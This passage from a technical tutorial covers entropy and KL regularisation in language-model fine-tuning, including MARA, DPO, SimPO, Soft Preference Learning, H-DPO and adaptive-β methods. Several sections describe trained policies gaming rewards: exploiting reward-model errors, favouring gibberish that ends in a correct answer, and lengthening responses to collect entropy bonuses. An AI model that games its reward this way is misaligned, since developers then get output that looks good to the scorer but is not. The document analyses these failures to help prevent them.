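Juneja and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, which appears to contradict this. They correctly prove that a KL-penalised optimum gives every response a positive probability if the reference model does. But a positive probability can be 10⁻⁴³, which is too small for the response ever to be sampled in practice. Varied output depends on the ratio between the responses' probabilities.

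Changing the kind of divergence doesn't solve the problem either. The usual penalty, the "reverse" KL, averages over the policy's outputs, while the "forward" KL averages over the reference model's. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a flexible model can match all the peaks of a distribution under either divergence. They trace the textbook description, in which the reverse form settles on one peak and the forward form covers them all, to fitting something too simple, such as a single bell curve, to a distribution with several peaks. A forward KL penalty has a different optimum, proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than any reward. But outputs with equal rewards still have the same relative probabilities as in the reference model.

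### Why training can collapse further than the optimum

The formula predicts that equally correct answers keep their relative probabilities, but a real run may lose some of them altogether, probably because the objective barely penalises dropping them. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that a policy π scores β·KL(π‖π*) below the optimum π*, using the same identity as in the pure maximum-entropy case. If a policy drops responses that together hold half of π*'s probability and rescales the rest, its divergence from π* is log 2. At β = 0.001, this lowers the objective by 0.0007 units of reward, far less than the standard error of about 0.009 in the average reward of 1,000 sampled answers, 90% of them correct.

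*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason, which applies when the network can't represent the exact optimum. For a reward of 1 or 0, the objective is the fraction of valid answers minus β times the divergence from the reference model. As β shrinks, any advantage in validity eventually outweighs any difference in divergence. Suppose a broad policy is valid 98% of the time with a divergence of 3 nats, and a narrow one is valid 99.9% of the time with a divergence of 10 nats. The narrow policy scores higher once β falls below 0.019/7, or about 0.003. The paper's prediction is qualitative and doesn't give the β at which a particular model will collapse.

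### Changing the reward to keep several answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of good responses so that the optimum makes them equally likely. The developer sets a threshold τ and leaves rewards below it alone. Among the responses that reach τ, the method picks as an anchor z the one that the reference model finds most probable, and gives every good response y the reward

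r̄(y) = r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

Substituting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r̄(y)/β) = π_ref(z)·exp(r(z)/β),

which is the same for every good response. In the two-response example with β = 0.1 and τ = 0.7, the anchor is the response with reward 0.75. The other response's reward falls from 1.0 to 0.94, and both become equally likely. The threshold thus removes any preference for excellent responses over merely good ones.

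In practice the algorithm takes the anchor from each batch of sampled responses. GX-Chen and colleagues tested it on language models, with checkable and open-ended tasks, and on a model that designs molecules. For the open-ended tasks, they set τ at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. On the paper's project page (2026), they report more diverse outputs with no loss of quality.

These results don't rule out a weakness in the exact optimum. Above the threshold, the reference model's term cancels, so the policy becomes uniform over all responses that pass. As under pure maximum entropy, these can include gibberish that ends in the right answer, and the method gives such strings a larger bonus because the reference model assigns them low probability. A run that starts from a competent model may never sample them, but a longer run has more chances to do so.

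*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of reaching that outcome. Rare good outcomes then receive more reward, and without a KL term the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. The paper keeps the KL penalty only to hold the policy near the reference model or to encourage exploration, and β no longer needs careful tuning to prevent collapse.

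### Robustness to a wrong reward

The exponential also magnifies mistakes in the reward. *GARDO* (2025) applies the same ratio to reward hacking in diffusion models rather than language models. If the learned reward wrongly ranks one sample above another and the reference model assigns them equal probability, the optimal policy makes the worse sample exp(gap/β) times as likely as the better one, where gap is the difference between their learned rewards. A mistaken gap of 0.1 makes the worse sample about 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01.

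This suggests that a higher temperature protects against errors in the reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, make a version of the idea exact. The entropy of π is the smallest value that −E_π[log q] can take over all distributions q, and it occurs at q = π. For a single response, the objective is therefore

E_π[r] + α·H(π) = min_q E_π[r(y) − α log q(y)].

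The right-hand side describes a game in which the developer picks a policy, and then an imaginary opponent picks q and changes the reward to r − α log q. The maximum-entropy policy earns the highest worst-case reward over the rewards the opponent can choose.

Eysenbach and Levine illustrate this with two actions whose rewards are 2 and 1. At α = 1, the optimal policy takes the first action 73% of the time. The opponent's most damaging choice raises both rewards to 2.31, so the policy earns 2.31. A policy that always takes the first action may earn only 2, because the opponent can put the whole increase on the other action. Since −log q is never negative, every reward in the set is at least as high as the original, and Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that these rewards are individually "easier". Taken literally, the result therefore gives no protection when the true reward is lower than the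 one used in training.

In an appendix, they find that raising α shrinks the set of rewards, which they call "somewhat surprising". For example, if the opponent raises both actions' rewards by the same amount, the increase must be at least α log 2, which is 0.07 at α = 0.1 and 0.69 at α = 1. They add that more robustness isn't always desirable, since a policy robust to everything may have to do nothing. They also consider which sets contain a given altered reward, but the appendix's text and figure caption are inconsistent about how temperature affects this.

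The shrinkage depends on a constant that has no effect on the best policy. With n possible responses, subtracting α log n from the objective turns the altered rewards into r − α log(n·q). These are lower than r wherever q exceeds 1/n, and the changes get larger as α rises. The same derivation works with a reference model in place of the uniform distribution:

E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = min_q E_π[r(y) − β log(q(y)/π_ref(y))]

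With a KL penalty, the opponent can lower a response's reward by up to β times its surprisal under the reference model. For a response with a reference probability of e⁻²⁰, the limit is 2 units at β = 0.1 and 0.2 units at β = 0.01. The penalty therefore protects most against a reward model that overrates text the reference model would rarely write, and this protection is proportional to β.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extend the analysis to changes in the environment. A larger α makes the policy robust to a larger set of these changes, because the set's size is at least the policy's entropy over an episode. The guarantee applies when training uses a pessimistic version of the reward, based on its logarithm, and they stress that robustness appears only at relatively large α. In one experiment, a simulated robot pushed a puck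 to a goal, and they moved the puck partway through. Policies trained at every temperature did well without the disturbance, but only the policy trained at the highest temperature coped with large disturbances. In another experiment, a robot inserted a peg into a hole that they moved in the most damaging direction. Only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded when the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and both it and the standard policy failed when the hole moved further.

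The 2021 paper's test of altered rewards is less informative. On four simulated control tasks, policies from both standard and maximum-entropy training earned high reward, but only the maximum-entropy policies did well on the worst-case reward. The worst-case reward is r − log π, which averages to the original reward plus the entropy, so the test scored the policies on the same objective that maximum-entropy training optimizes.

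The 2019 paper also describes a problem for which the best temperature can be derived. An agent assigns probability p(y) to response y being the right one, and samples from a fixed policy π until it succeeds. The expected number of attempts is Σ_y p(y)/π(y), which is smallest when π is proportional to the square root of p. If log p is the reward, this is the Boltzmann policy at α = 2. With two candidates at 90% and 10%, that policy tries them 75% and 25% of the time and needs 1.6 attempts on average. At α = 1 the average is 2. An agent that always tries the likelier candidate has a 10% chance of never succeeding. Eysenbach and Levine confirmed the result in simulations with five possible actions.

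### When entropy favours the wrong action

A policy that is robust to altered rewards can do worse on the reward the developer actually has. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which an agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. The agent then picks a second number. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other number gives −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1. The best plan is to enter the good state and then act precisely, for a reward of 1.

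Zhang and colleagues set α = 1, which gives the bad state a higher soft value than the good one. The good state's soft value is about −0.6 because only a tenth of the possible second moves there are safe. The bad state's is about −0.3 because the agent can act at random there without reducing its reward. The optimal maximum-entropy policy therefore enters the bad state about 58% of the time. The preference reverses when α falls to just under 0.9. In their experiment, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard maximum-entropy algorithm for robot control, converged on the wrong half of the range, while PPO, without the entropy objective, found the correct half.

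They also prove that such traps can exist in any decision problem with continuous actions. Inserting extra states with suitable rewards can make the maximum-entropy policy at a chosen state follow any distribution, while leaving the true optimal policy unchanged. Doing this at every state can make the maximum-entropy optimum the worst policy in the original problem. The theorem shows that the damage has no general limit, but it doesn't establish how often natural tasks contain traps.

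The evidence from realistic tasks is mixed. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, all of which need precise actions at critical moments. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, reaching a goal behind a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. The two algorithms differ in more than their use of entropy, so Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of SAC that ignores the entropy term wherever it distorts the values too much. This version corrected most of the errors in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks, which supports their explanation. They don't propose it as a practical algorithm, because comparing the values with and without the entropy term everywhere is unrealistic in large problems.

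The two lines of work are compatible. Eysenbach and Levine prove that the maximum-entropy policy performs best under the worst reward in a set, and Zhang and colleagues show how much it can lose on the original reward. Neither group trained a language model, but GX-Chen and colleagues did. The trap can in principle also occur in text, because a position where any of 50,000 tokens is equally good gains 10.8α in soft value, or 1.08 at α = 0.1. A KL penalty removes this bonus for having many options, because it weights continuations by their probability under the reference model.

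### Choosing a value

A developer can start by fixing the reward scale. One way is to sample 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the starting model, find the typical standard deviation of the rewards within a prompt, and divide all rewards by that one number throughout the run. (Dividing each prompt's rewards by their own standard deviation gives every prompt a different effective temperature.)

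The next step is a sweep in powers of ten. With a KL penalty and rewards on this scale, β = 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 cover a wide range. A one-unit reward gap between two responses changes the reference model's odds by about 10% at β = 10 and by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ at β = 0.01. With an entropy bonus and no reference model, the sweep has to start much lower. By the earlier calculation, if a single 1,000-token response earns 10 and all others earn nothing, the policy produces mostly noise above about α = 0.0009.

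The samples used to fix the scale can also preview the KL sweep without any training. Weighting each response by exp(r/β), and rescaling the weights for each prompt to sum to one, gives an estimate of the optimum's expected reward. If one response out of 16 gets nearly all the weight, the optimum lies mostly among responses too rare to appear in the sample, and finding out what happens at that β requires a training run.

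After the runs, the developer should compare them on both reward and entropy. At the optima, reward never rises and entropy never falls as α increases, so maximizing either one alone would always select one end of the sweep. If the objective includes a KL penalty, the developer should also compare the divergence from the reference model. All the measurements should use fresh samples drawn at T = 1, with entropy and divergence summed over each response.

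The reward lost per nat of divergence saved can show when a run has fallen short of its optimum. Between runs at β = 0.1 and β = 1, it should be between 0.1 and 1 units of reward. If it is well outside that range, by more than sampling noise explains, at least one run has not reached its optimum. This can happen when training with a checker drives entropy down quickly.

The choice among the remaining values depends on the task. For translation or arithmetic, a reasonable rule is to take the largest coefficient whose reward is indistinguishable from the best across several random seeds. For open-ended writing, the developer has to decide how much reward to give up for extra variety, try intermediate values about a factor of three apart, and have people compare the outputs.

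## Training offline from preference pairs

Developers can train a policy towards the KL-penalised optimum without fitting a reward model or sampling from the policy during training. They need only a fixed set of preference pairs, each with a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. Researchers call this offline training because the policy never learns from its own new responses. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023.

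### Turning the optimum into a loss

DPO starts from the optimal policy under the usual KL penalty (α = β):

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Take logarithms, multiply by β and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute the last term, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But the formula that developers use to fit reward models, called the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on differences in reward. It gives the probability that people prefer y_w to y_l as σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

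r_w − r_l = β log[π*(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π*(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]

DPO replaces the unknown π* with the network's own π. If m is the resulting right-hand side, the DPO loss is the average of −log σ(m) over the dataset, and minimising it makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This loss has the same form as the loss for fitting a reward model, except that it computes the rewards from the policy's log probabilities.

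The same steps work for pure maximum entropy (β = 0), as Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show. The optimum is exp(r/α)/Z(x), so the reward is

r(x, y) = α log π*(y | x) + α log Z(x).

The normalising constant cancels again, which leaves a loss with no reference model in it:

loss = −log σ(α log π(y_w | x) − α log π(y_l | x))

### What the pairs leave undetermined

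Each step of DPO raises the log probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength proportional to β·σ(−m). Here σ(−m) is the probability of the wrong choice under the policy's implied reward. It is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference model and m = 0, and falls to 0.018 at m = 4. Reaching m = 4 requires the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one to rise by a factor of e⁴⁰ at β = 0.1 and e⁴⁰⁰ at β = 0.01.

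If many people judge the same pair and 80% of them prefer one response, the loss is lowest at m = log 4, and training can converge there. With only one judgement per pair, the loss keeps falling as m grows, so a flexible enough network has no finite optimum at any β. The learning rate, the number of passes over the data and β then together limit how far the policy moves.

The DPO loss depends on the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses only through their ratio. Training can therefore lower both, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor, and the lost probability goes to responses that aren't in the data. The proof that DPO has the same optimum as reinforcement learning assumes preferences that cover everything the policy might write.

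This gap in the data partly helps the reference-free loss. A typical preference pair contains two fluent responses, so no training example directly raises the probability of gibberish. Training can therefore improve a competent starting model without bringing it close to the noisy optimum of pure maximum entropy.

### SimPO

The most successful reference-free method differs from the derived loss in two ways. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divide each log probability by the response's length |y| in tokens, and subtract a fixed margin γ:

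loss = −log σ((b/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (b/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ)

(They write β for b, although SimPO has no reference model for it to weigh.)

Dividing by length corrects a bias against long responses. At an average of −0.5 nats per token, a 100-token response has a log probability of −50 and a 200-token response has −100. If people prefer the longer one, the loss without division can be small only if the policy inflates the probability of long text. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, their models wrote longer and worse responses. Average log probability is also close to the quantity that guides generation. After DPO training, the preferred response had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs.

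The margin γ keeps the two responses apart by a set amount. Quality first improved and then declined as γ increased. Meng and colleagues recommend b between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. With b = 2 and γ = 1, a pair still has half its maximum influence when the preferred response leads by 0.5 nats per token. For two responses of 200 tokens, that lead makes the preferred one e¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the other.

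Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges answers to 805 questions against those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the main score is a win rate corrected for length. Their own fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B scored 21.5% after SimPO and 15.1% after DPO, and an off-the-shelf chat version scored 32.1% and 26.8%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries, SimPO beat DPO by 16.6% to 10.4% on the first model and by 21.0% to 16.3% on the second, where a third method, CPO, scored higher than both at 22.6%. Scores on the MT-Bench benchmark hardly differed. SimPO is a strong practical method on this evidence, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the reference model, because the length division and the margin changed as well.

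### Is the length division a temperature?

In the late 2025 version of their paper, Çağatan and Akgün claimed that SimPO is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. They set α = b/|y| in the reference-free loss and described the result as an adaptive temperature that is lower for longer responses. In a copy from April 2026, they instead treat the length division and the margin as empirical additions that don't follow from the derivation, although they still describe SimPO as a maximum-entropy solution in the conclusion.

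The later wording is the more accurate one, as a short calculation confirms. (The calculation is not taken from their paper.) Let the temperature depend on the response, with α(y) = b/|y|, so that the objective for one prompt is

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) r(y) − Σ_y α(y) π(y) log π(y).

Add a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities sum to one, and differentiate with respect to π(y):

r(y) − α(y)(log π(y) + 1) − λ = 0

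r(y) = (b/|y|) log π(y) + b/|y| + λ

With a constant temperature, the last two terms are the same for every response, so both disappear when one reward is subtracted from another. Here only λ disappears:

r_w − r_l = (b/|y_w|) log π(y_w) − (b/|y_l|) log π(y_l) + b(1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|)

SimPO's loss lacks the final term. At b = 2.5, the term is 0.0025 for a preferred response of 200 tokens and a rejected one of 250, which is negligible beside a margin of 0.5 or more. It is zero when the lengths are equal. If both responses have at least 100 tokens, it is smaller than 0.025 and changes the predicted preference by less than one percentage point. The term matters for short answers. It is 0.45 for lengths of 5 and 50 tokens, and 2.25 for lengths of 1 and 10, which is larger than any margin Meng and colleagues recommend.

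For long responses, then, SimPO without its margin is very nearly the correct loss for an objective with temperature b/|y|. This objective differs from an ordinary entropy bonus because its temperature falls as responses get longer. Between two responses of the same length L, a reward gap of 0.1 produces odds of exp(0.1·L/b) at the optimum. With b = 2, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 for responses of 200 tokens and e⁵⁰ to 1 for responses of 1,000 tokens. A developer who treats b as a single temperature will expect far more variety in long answers than the objective allows.

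The margin doesn't come from the entropy objective either, and it stops the formula from being a model of preferences. If two responses have equal implied rewards and γ = 1, the formula gives each a 27% chance of winning, but the two chances should add up to 100%.

### Why SimPO is stable offline

SimPO lacks a KL penalty, yet Meng and colleagues measured only a small divergence from the starting model. They attribute this to a low learning rate, preference data that cover many subjects, and the tendency of large models to learn new data without forgetting old skills. Çağatan and Akgün add that the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, since one SimPO configuration for Llama 3 uses a higher rate than DPO does.

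A common explanation is that the training responses are in-distribution, meaning ordinary text of the kind the starting model writes. An online policy can produce strange responses that a reward model overrates, and in Çağatan and Akgün's online runs, entropy bonuses without a reference model often led to overoptimisation. An offline policy never trains on such responses. This protection is incomplete, because the policy's implied reward can still become unreliable outside the data, and offline methods sometimes overoptimise before finishing one pass through the data.

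Çağatan and Akgün suggest that the fixed margin supplies much of what the reference model does in DPO. Rearranging m in the DPO loss shows the similarity:

m = β log[π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)] − β log[π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]

The reference model's probabilities never change during training, so the second term is a constant for each pair, in the same position as γ. If the reference model already favours the preferred response, the policy has to favour it by more to reach the same loss. In DPO training of a one-billion-parameter model, the reference log ratio stayed within a fairly narrow range, so it behaved roughly like a fixed margin.

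Çağatan and Akgün plotted averages over batches, so the measurement is weaker support than it appears. Individual pairs could differ widely, especially in length, and still produce a steady average. They also note that a reference model can adapt the margin to each pair, and that large margins combined with high learning rates make overoptimisation worse. They conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient for stability in offline training. They used a single random seed for each run and describe the evidence for their mechanism as correlational.

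### Raising the entropy weight for variety

DPO uses one coefficient for entropy and for agreement with the reference model. Keeping α and β separate in the derivation gives a loss that covers all the cases so far except SimPO's additions:

loss = −log σ(α log[π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)] − β log[π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

Its optimum is the general one, π_ref(y | x)^(β/α)·exp(r(x, y)/α)/Z(x). *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calls this method Soft Preference Learning and sets α above β to make responses more varied.

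Their argument concerns raters who disagree. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer one of two responses and the reference model gives both the same probability. The Bradley–Terry rewards then differ by log 4, and the optimal policy favors the majority's response by odds of 4^(1/α) to 1. With α = β = 0.1, the odds are about a million to one, so the policy almost never chooses the minority's response. At α = 1 they are 4 to 1, matching the raters' split. If the reference model gives the responses different probabilities, these odds are multiplied by the reference model's odds raised to the power β/α.

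Proportional odds aren't always desirable. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of cases in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about chatbot replies, and that much of this disagreement is probably random error. A policy that exaggerates the majority view filters out some of this error. Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between β and 1.

For open-ended conversation, they trained Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF with β = 0.1 and α from 0.1 to 1.1. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of variety against three measures of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature in all nine combinations, and in six of them it beat every sampling method they tried. Quality declined as α increased, but even at the highest setting the output wasn't mostly nonsense.

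The exact optimum at that setting would be far worse, because its exponent β/α of 1/11 strongly flattens the reference model's distribution. The data probably explain the difference again. The run used 5,000 batches of eight pairs, and setting α above β mainly reduced the separation between responses that were already fluent.

The experiments on mathematics show a drawback of variety. Slocum and colleagues trained another version of Mistral 7B with β = 0.1, sampled up to 128 solutions per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them was right. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, which is harder.

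| Problems | Solutions sampled | DPO (α = β) | α = 1.1β | α = 1.2β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 1 | 34.2% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

A 10% increase in α lowered performance by ten percentage points on easy problems with one attempt, but raised it by nearly ten on hard problems with 128 attempts. The best ratio differed between the two datasets, and a further small increase turned the gain on GSM8K into a loss. Raising the DPO model's sampling temperature to 1.1 achieved part of the gain on GSM8K (54.1%). With a sampling rule that discards very unlikely tokens, DPO did best on hard problems in GSM8K and Soft Preference Learning did best on those in MATH. The method is therefore worth using mainly when a checker can pick the right answer from many attempts.

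Slocum and colleagues also tested models on multiple-choice questions, where a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer 70% probability. DPO made the model overconfident. Raising α corrected the overconfidence, and ratios slightly above 1 also improved accuracy.

### Lowering the entropy weight for precision

H-DPO, introduced at almost the same time in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2025), uses the same loss for the opposite purpose. It sets α below β to get a sharper policy. The paper's own α is the ratio of the two weights, α/β in the notation used here, so its "α = 0.9" with β = 0.01 means an entropy weight of 0.009. The exponent on the reference model is then 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

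They motivate the change by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks and showing that lowering the entropy weight moves the curve onto one peak. GX-Chen and colleagues' objection to such examples also applies here, so this example is only suggestive.

The experiments are better evidence. Omura and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset rated by GPT-4, with β = 0.01 and three random seeds. They tested it on mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and following instructions (IFEval). The table gives average scores in per cent, with standard errors, and the entropy per token in nats.

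| α/β | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 ± 1.8 | 28.8 ± 0.5 | 31.8 ± 0.2 | 59.6 ± 0.7 | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 27.8 ± 1.4 | 30.7 ± 0.4 | 32.4 ± 0.03 | 60.2 ± 0.3 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 ± 2.3 | 29.6 ± 0.5 | 32.3 ± 0.2 | 60.9 ± 0.5 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 ± 1.2 | 27.8 ± 0.7 | 31.9 ± 0.2 | 59.9 ± 0.6 | 0.98 |

Ratios of 0.9 and 0.95 improved all four averages, but the gains are small, and the one on GSM8K is within the noise. The scores were measured at a sampling temperature of 0 or 0.1, where the model nearly always picks its most probable token. Uniformly sharpening every token distribution would hardly change such output, so the gains, if real, must come from training having changed which tokens are most probable.

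DPO with β = 0.009 has the same entropy weight as H-DPO at a ratio of 0.9, and differs only in giving the reference model a weight of 0.009 instead of 0.01. It scored 25.1% on GSM8K and 26.4% on HumanEval, below H-DPO on both, so lowering DPO's single coefficient didn't reproduce the benefit. Results were less encouraging for a smaller model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. At a ratio of 0.9, its IFEval score rose from 22.6% to 23.7%, but its HumanEval score fell from 2.7% to 0.6%.

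The two methods' results agree more than their aims suggest. Omura and colleagues found that a ratio of 1.1 worked best on HumanEval when they took the best of more than 100 attempts, which fits Slocum and colleagues' results on hard mathematics. On GSM8K, Omura and colleagues did better with ratios below 1, even for repeated attempts. But they used an unselected sample of problems, and Slocum and colleagues found an advantage for high ratios only on the hard ones. The values of β also differed by a factor of ten, so either group's best ratio would need retesting at a different β.

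Omura and colleagues suggest an easy way to decide whether to set the ratio above or below 1, which is to train with ordinary DPO first and measure the results at several sampling temperatures. A ratio just below 1 is worth trying if lower temperatures help on the task, and one just above 1 if they hurt.

### Varying β between batches

All these methods fix their coefficients before training. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue that the best β depends on how different the two responses in a pair are. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on two versions of a human preference dataset. In the first, the paired responses were close in quality. In the second, a weaker model's output replaced the rejected responses, so each pair had an obvious winner. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered one model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the close pairs, but a higher β generally helped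 on the pairs with an obvious winner.

Their rule estimates the difference from the policy itself. For each pair, M is the value of m in the DPO loss at a baseline β₀, usually 0.1. Each batch then uses

β = [1 + a·(average M in the batch − M₀)]·β₀,

where M₀ is a moving average of M over earlier batches and a, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the adjustment. A filter based on how far each pair's M lies from M₀ reduces the influence of outliers, such as pairs with the wrong label.

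A larger β makes the policy stop separating an easy pair sooner. Suppose M = 3 for one pair and the rule doubles β for its batch. Then m rises from 3 to 6, and the pair's weight in the gradient, β·σ(−m), falls by about 90%. Wu and colleagues claim improvements of more than 10% in win rate, as judged by GPT-4, on models of three sizes.

They set β per batch because setting it separately for each pair made training unstable. One possible reason is that the formula can make β negative. With a = 0.5 and M₀ = 1, a pair with M = −2 would get a β of −0.5β₀, which reverses the direction of the preference unless the code prevents negative values. Averaging over a batch makes such extremes rarer, but it also gives easy and hard pairs in the same batch the same β. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) object in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* that the result also depends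 on the batch size.

### Varying β between pairs

Lee and colleagues' method, ε-DPO, adjusts β for each pair in small steps. It estimates how strongly the policy would favour the preferred response if training had used a slightly lower or higher β, and moves β in whichever direction increases the preference:

- If log[π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)] rises steadily as β falls, the pair gets β/(1 + ε).
- If it rises steadily as β increases, the pair gets β/(1 − ε).
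- Otherwise β stays the same.

The average over the batch becomes the starting β for the next one.

Training a separate model for each β would take far too much compute, so Lee and colleagues estimate the two alternatives from logits that DPO already computes. For the lower β they use (1 + ε) times the policy's logits minus ε times the reference model's, and for the higher β, (1 − ε) times the policy's logits plus ε times the reference model's. The formula for the optimum justifies this mixture for whole responses, but applying it to each token is an approximation because it ignores how changing β alters the soft values of later text. The method also assumes that the current policy is the optimum for the current β, which is a poor assumption early in a run.

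Lee and colleagues report better results than β-DPO and most other offline methods on general chat benchmarks, using instruction-tuned models trained on UltraFeedback. They use a separate β for each pair, which Wu and colleagues reported to be unstable. The two findings are compatible because ε limits each of Lee and colleagues' adjustments to a small factor, whereas Wu and colleagues' formula can change β by any amount.

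Small changes can still accumulate. If ε = 0.01 and 60% of pairs in every batch lower β while the rest raise it, β falls by about 0.2% per step and by about 85% over 1,000 steps. The rule has no term that pulls β back to the developer's chosen value.

The DPO derivation still holds if β varies only with the prompt, because Z(x) still cancels and each prompt has its own temperature. In both methods, however, β also depends on the responses and on the policy during training. The optimum therefore moves as the policy changes, so developers can't use the initial β to predict how far the finished model will be from the reference model and have to measure that divergence on fresh samples.

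## Training online against a learned reward model

In online training, the policy generates responses and a frozen reward model scores them, whereas DPO and SimPO learn from responses collected in advance. Each update changes the responses the policy generates, so they can become unlike any that people compared in the reward model's training data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reward hacking, unstable optimisation and this shift as the central concerns of RLHF.

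### Sample, score, shape, update

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model gives each finished response a score r.
3. The code shapes the reward. With a KL penalty it becomes r − β(log π(y) − log π_ref(y)), and with an entropy bonus it becomes r − α log π(y).
4. The update makes responses with high shaped rewards more probable and those with low shaped rewards less probable.

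The last step needs a baseline to separate high rewards from low ones. PPO trains another network to predict this baseline. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) instead samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. If four summaries of a post have shaped rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the best one gets a weight of 2 − 2/3, or about 1.33, the worst gets about −1.33, and the middle two get zero.

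### Two ways to add entropy

Shaping works because of a cancellation in the gradient. The policy appears twice in the entropy, once as the distribution that generates the responses and once inside the logarithm, so differentiating the objective gives two terms:

∇(E[r] + α·H(π)) = E[(r − α log π(y))·∇log π(y)] − α·E[∇log π(y)]

The final average is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The rest is the ordinary policy gradient for a reward of r − α log π(y), with the logarithm treated as a fixed number. Adding −α log π for the sampled tokens to the objective and differentiating it directly gives only the final term, which is zero on average, so this bonus adds noise to the gradient without encouraging entropy.

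The loss bonus described earlier avoids this mistake by computing the full next-token entropy at every prefix in the batch. But it treats those prefixes as fixed, so it doesn't follow the gradient of response entropy.

The loss bonus does have the advantage of being less noisy than reward shaping. Suppose a response has 50 tokens whose surprisals vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats. The total surprisal then has a standard deviation of about 11 nats, so shaping with α = 0.05 adds noise of about 0.5 to each reward. The loss bonus avoids this sampling noise because it averages over the whole vocabulary at each prefix. However, it estimates a different gradient from the correct one, which shaping estimates with more noise.

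### Why response entropy pays for length

Response entropy is a sum over tokens, so every additional uncertain token adds to it, and a policy can increase its entropy bonus by rambling. At one nat per token and α = 0.05, 20 extra tokens add one unit of reward. If the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 1, that is as much as the policy would gain by moving from an average response to one better than 84% of the others.

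The incentive is strong. If every response had the same reward, the exact optimum under pure maximum entropy would be to make all strings up to the length limit equally likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 99.998% of those strings have the maximum length, because each extra position multiplies the number of strings by 50,000.

A KL penalty doesn't create this incentive, because extra tokens add nothing to the divergence if they are drawn from the reference model's distribution and increase it otherwise.

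The loss bonus doesn't reward length either, since it doesn't account for which prefixes the policy visits. It can still lengthen responses as a side effect. At a natural stopping point, a good policy might give the end-of-text token a probability of 98%. Raising the entropy there lowers that probability, so the response continues more often.

Dividing log π(y) by the response's length removes the payment for extra tokens. The bonus is then the average surprisal per token, multiplied by a coefficient b:

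shaped reward = r − (b/|y|) log π(y)

This creates a milder distortion, because predictable tokens now lower the average. As in the SimPO calculation, varying lengths also leave an extra term, which here is a bonus of b/|y| for brevity. At b = 0.5, the bonus for 25 tokens is only 0.02, too small to matter for ordinary summaries.

### Entropy and KL on a summarisation task

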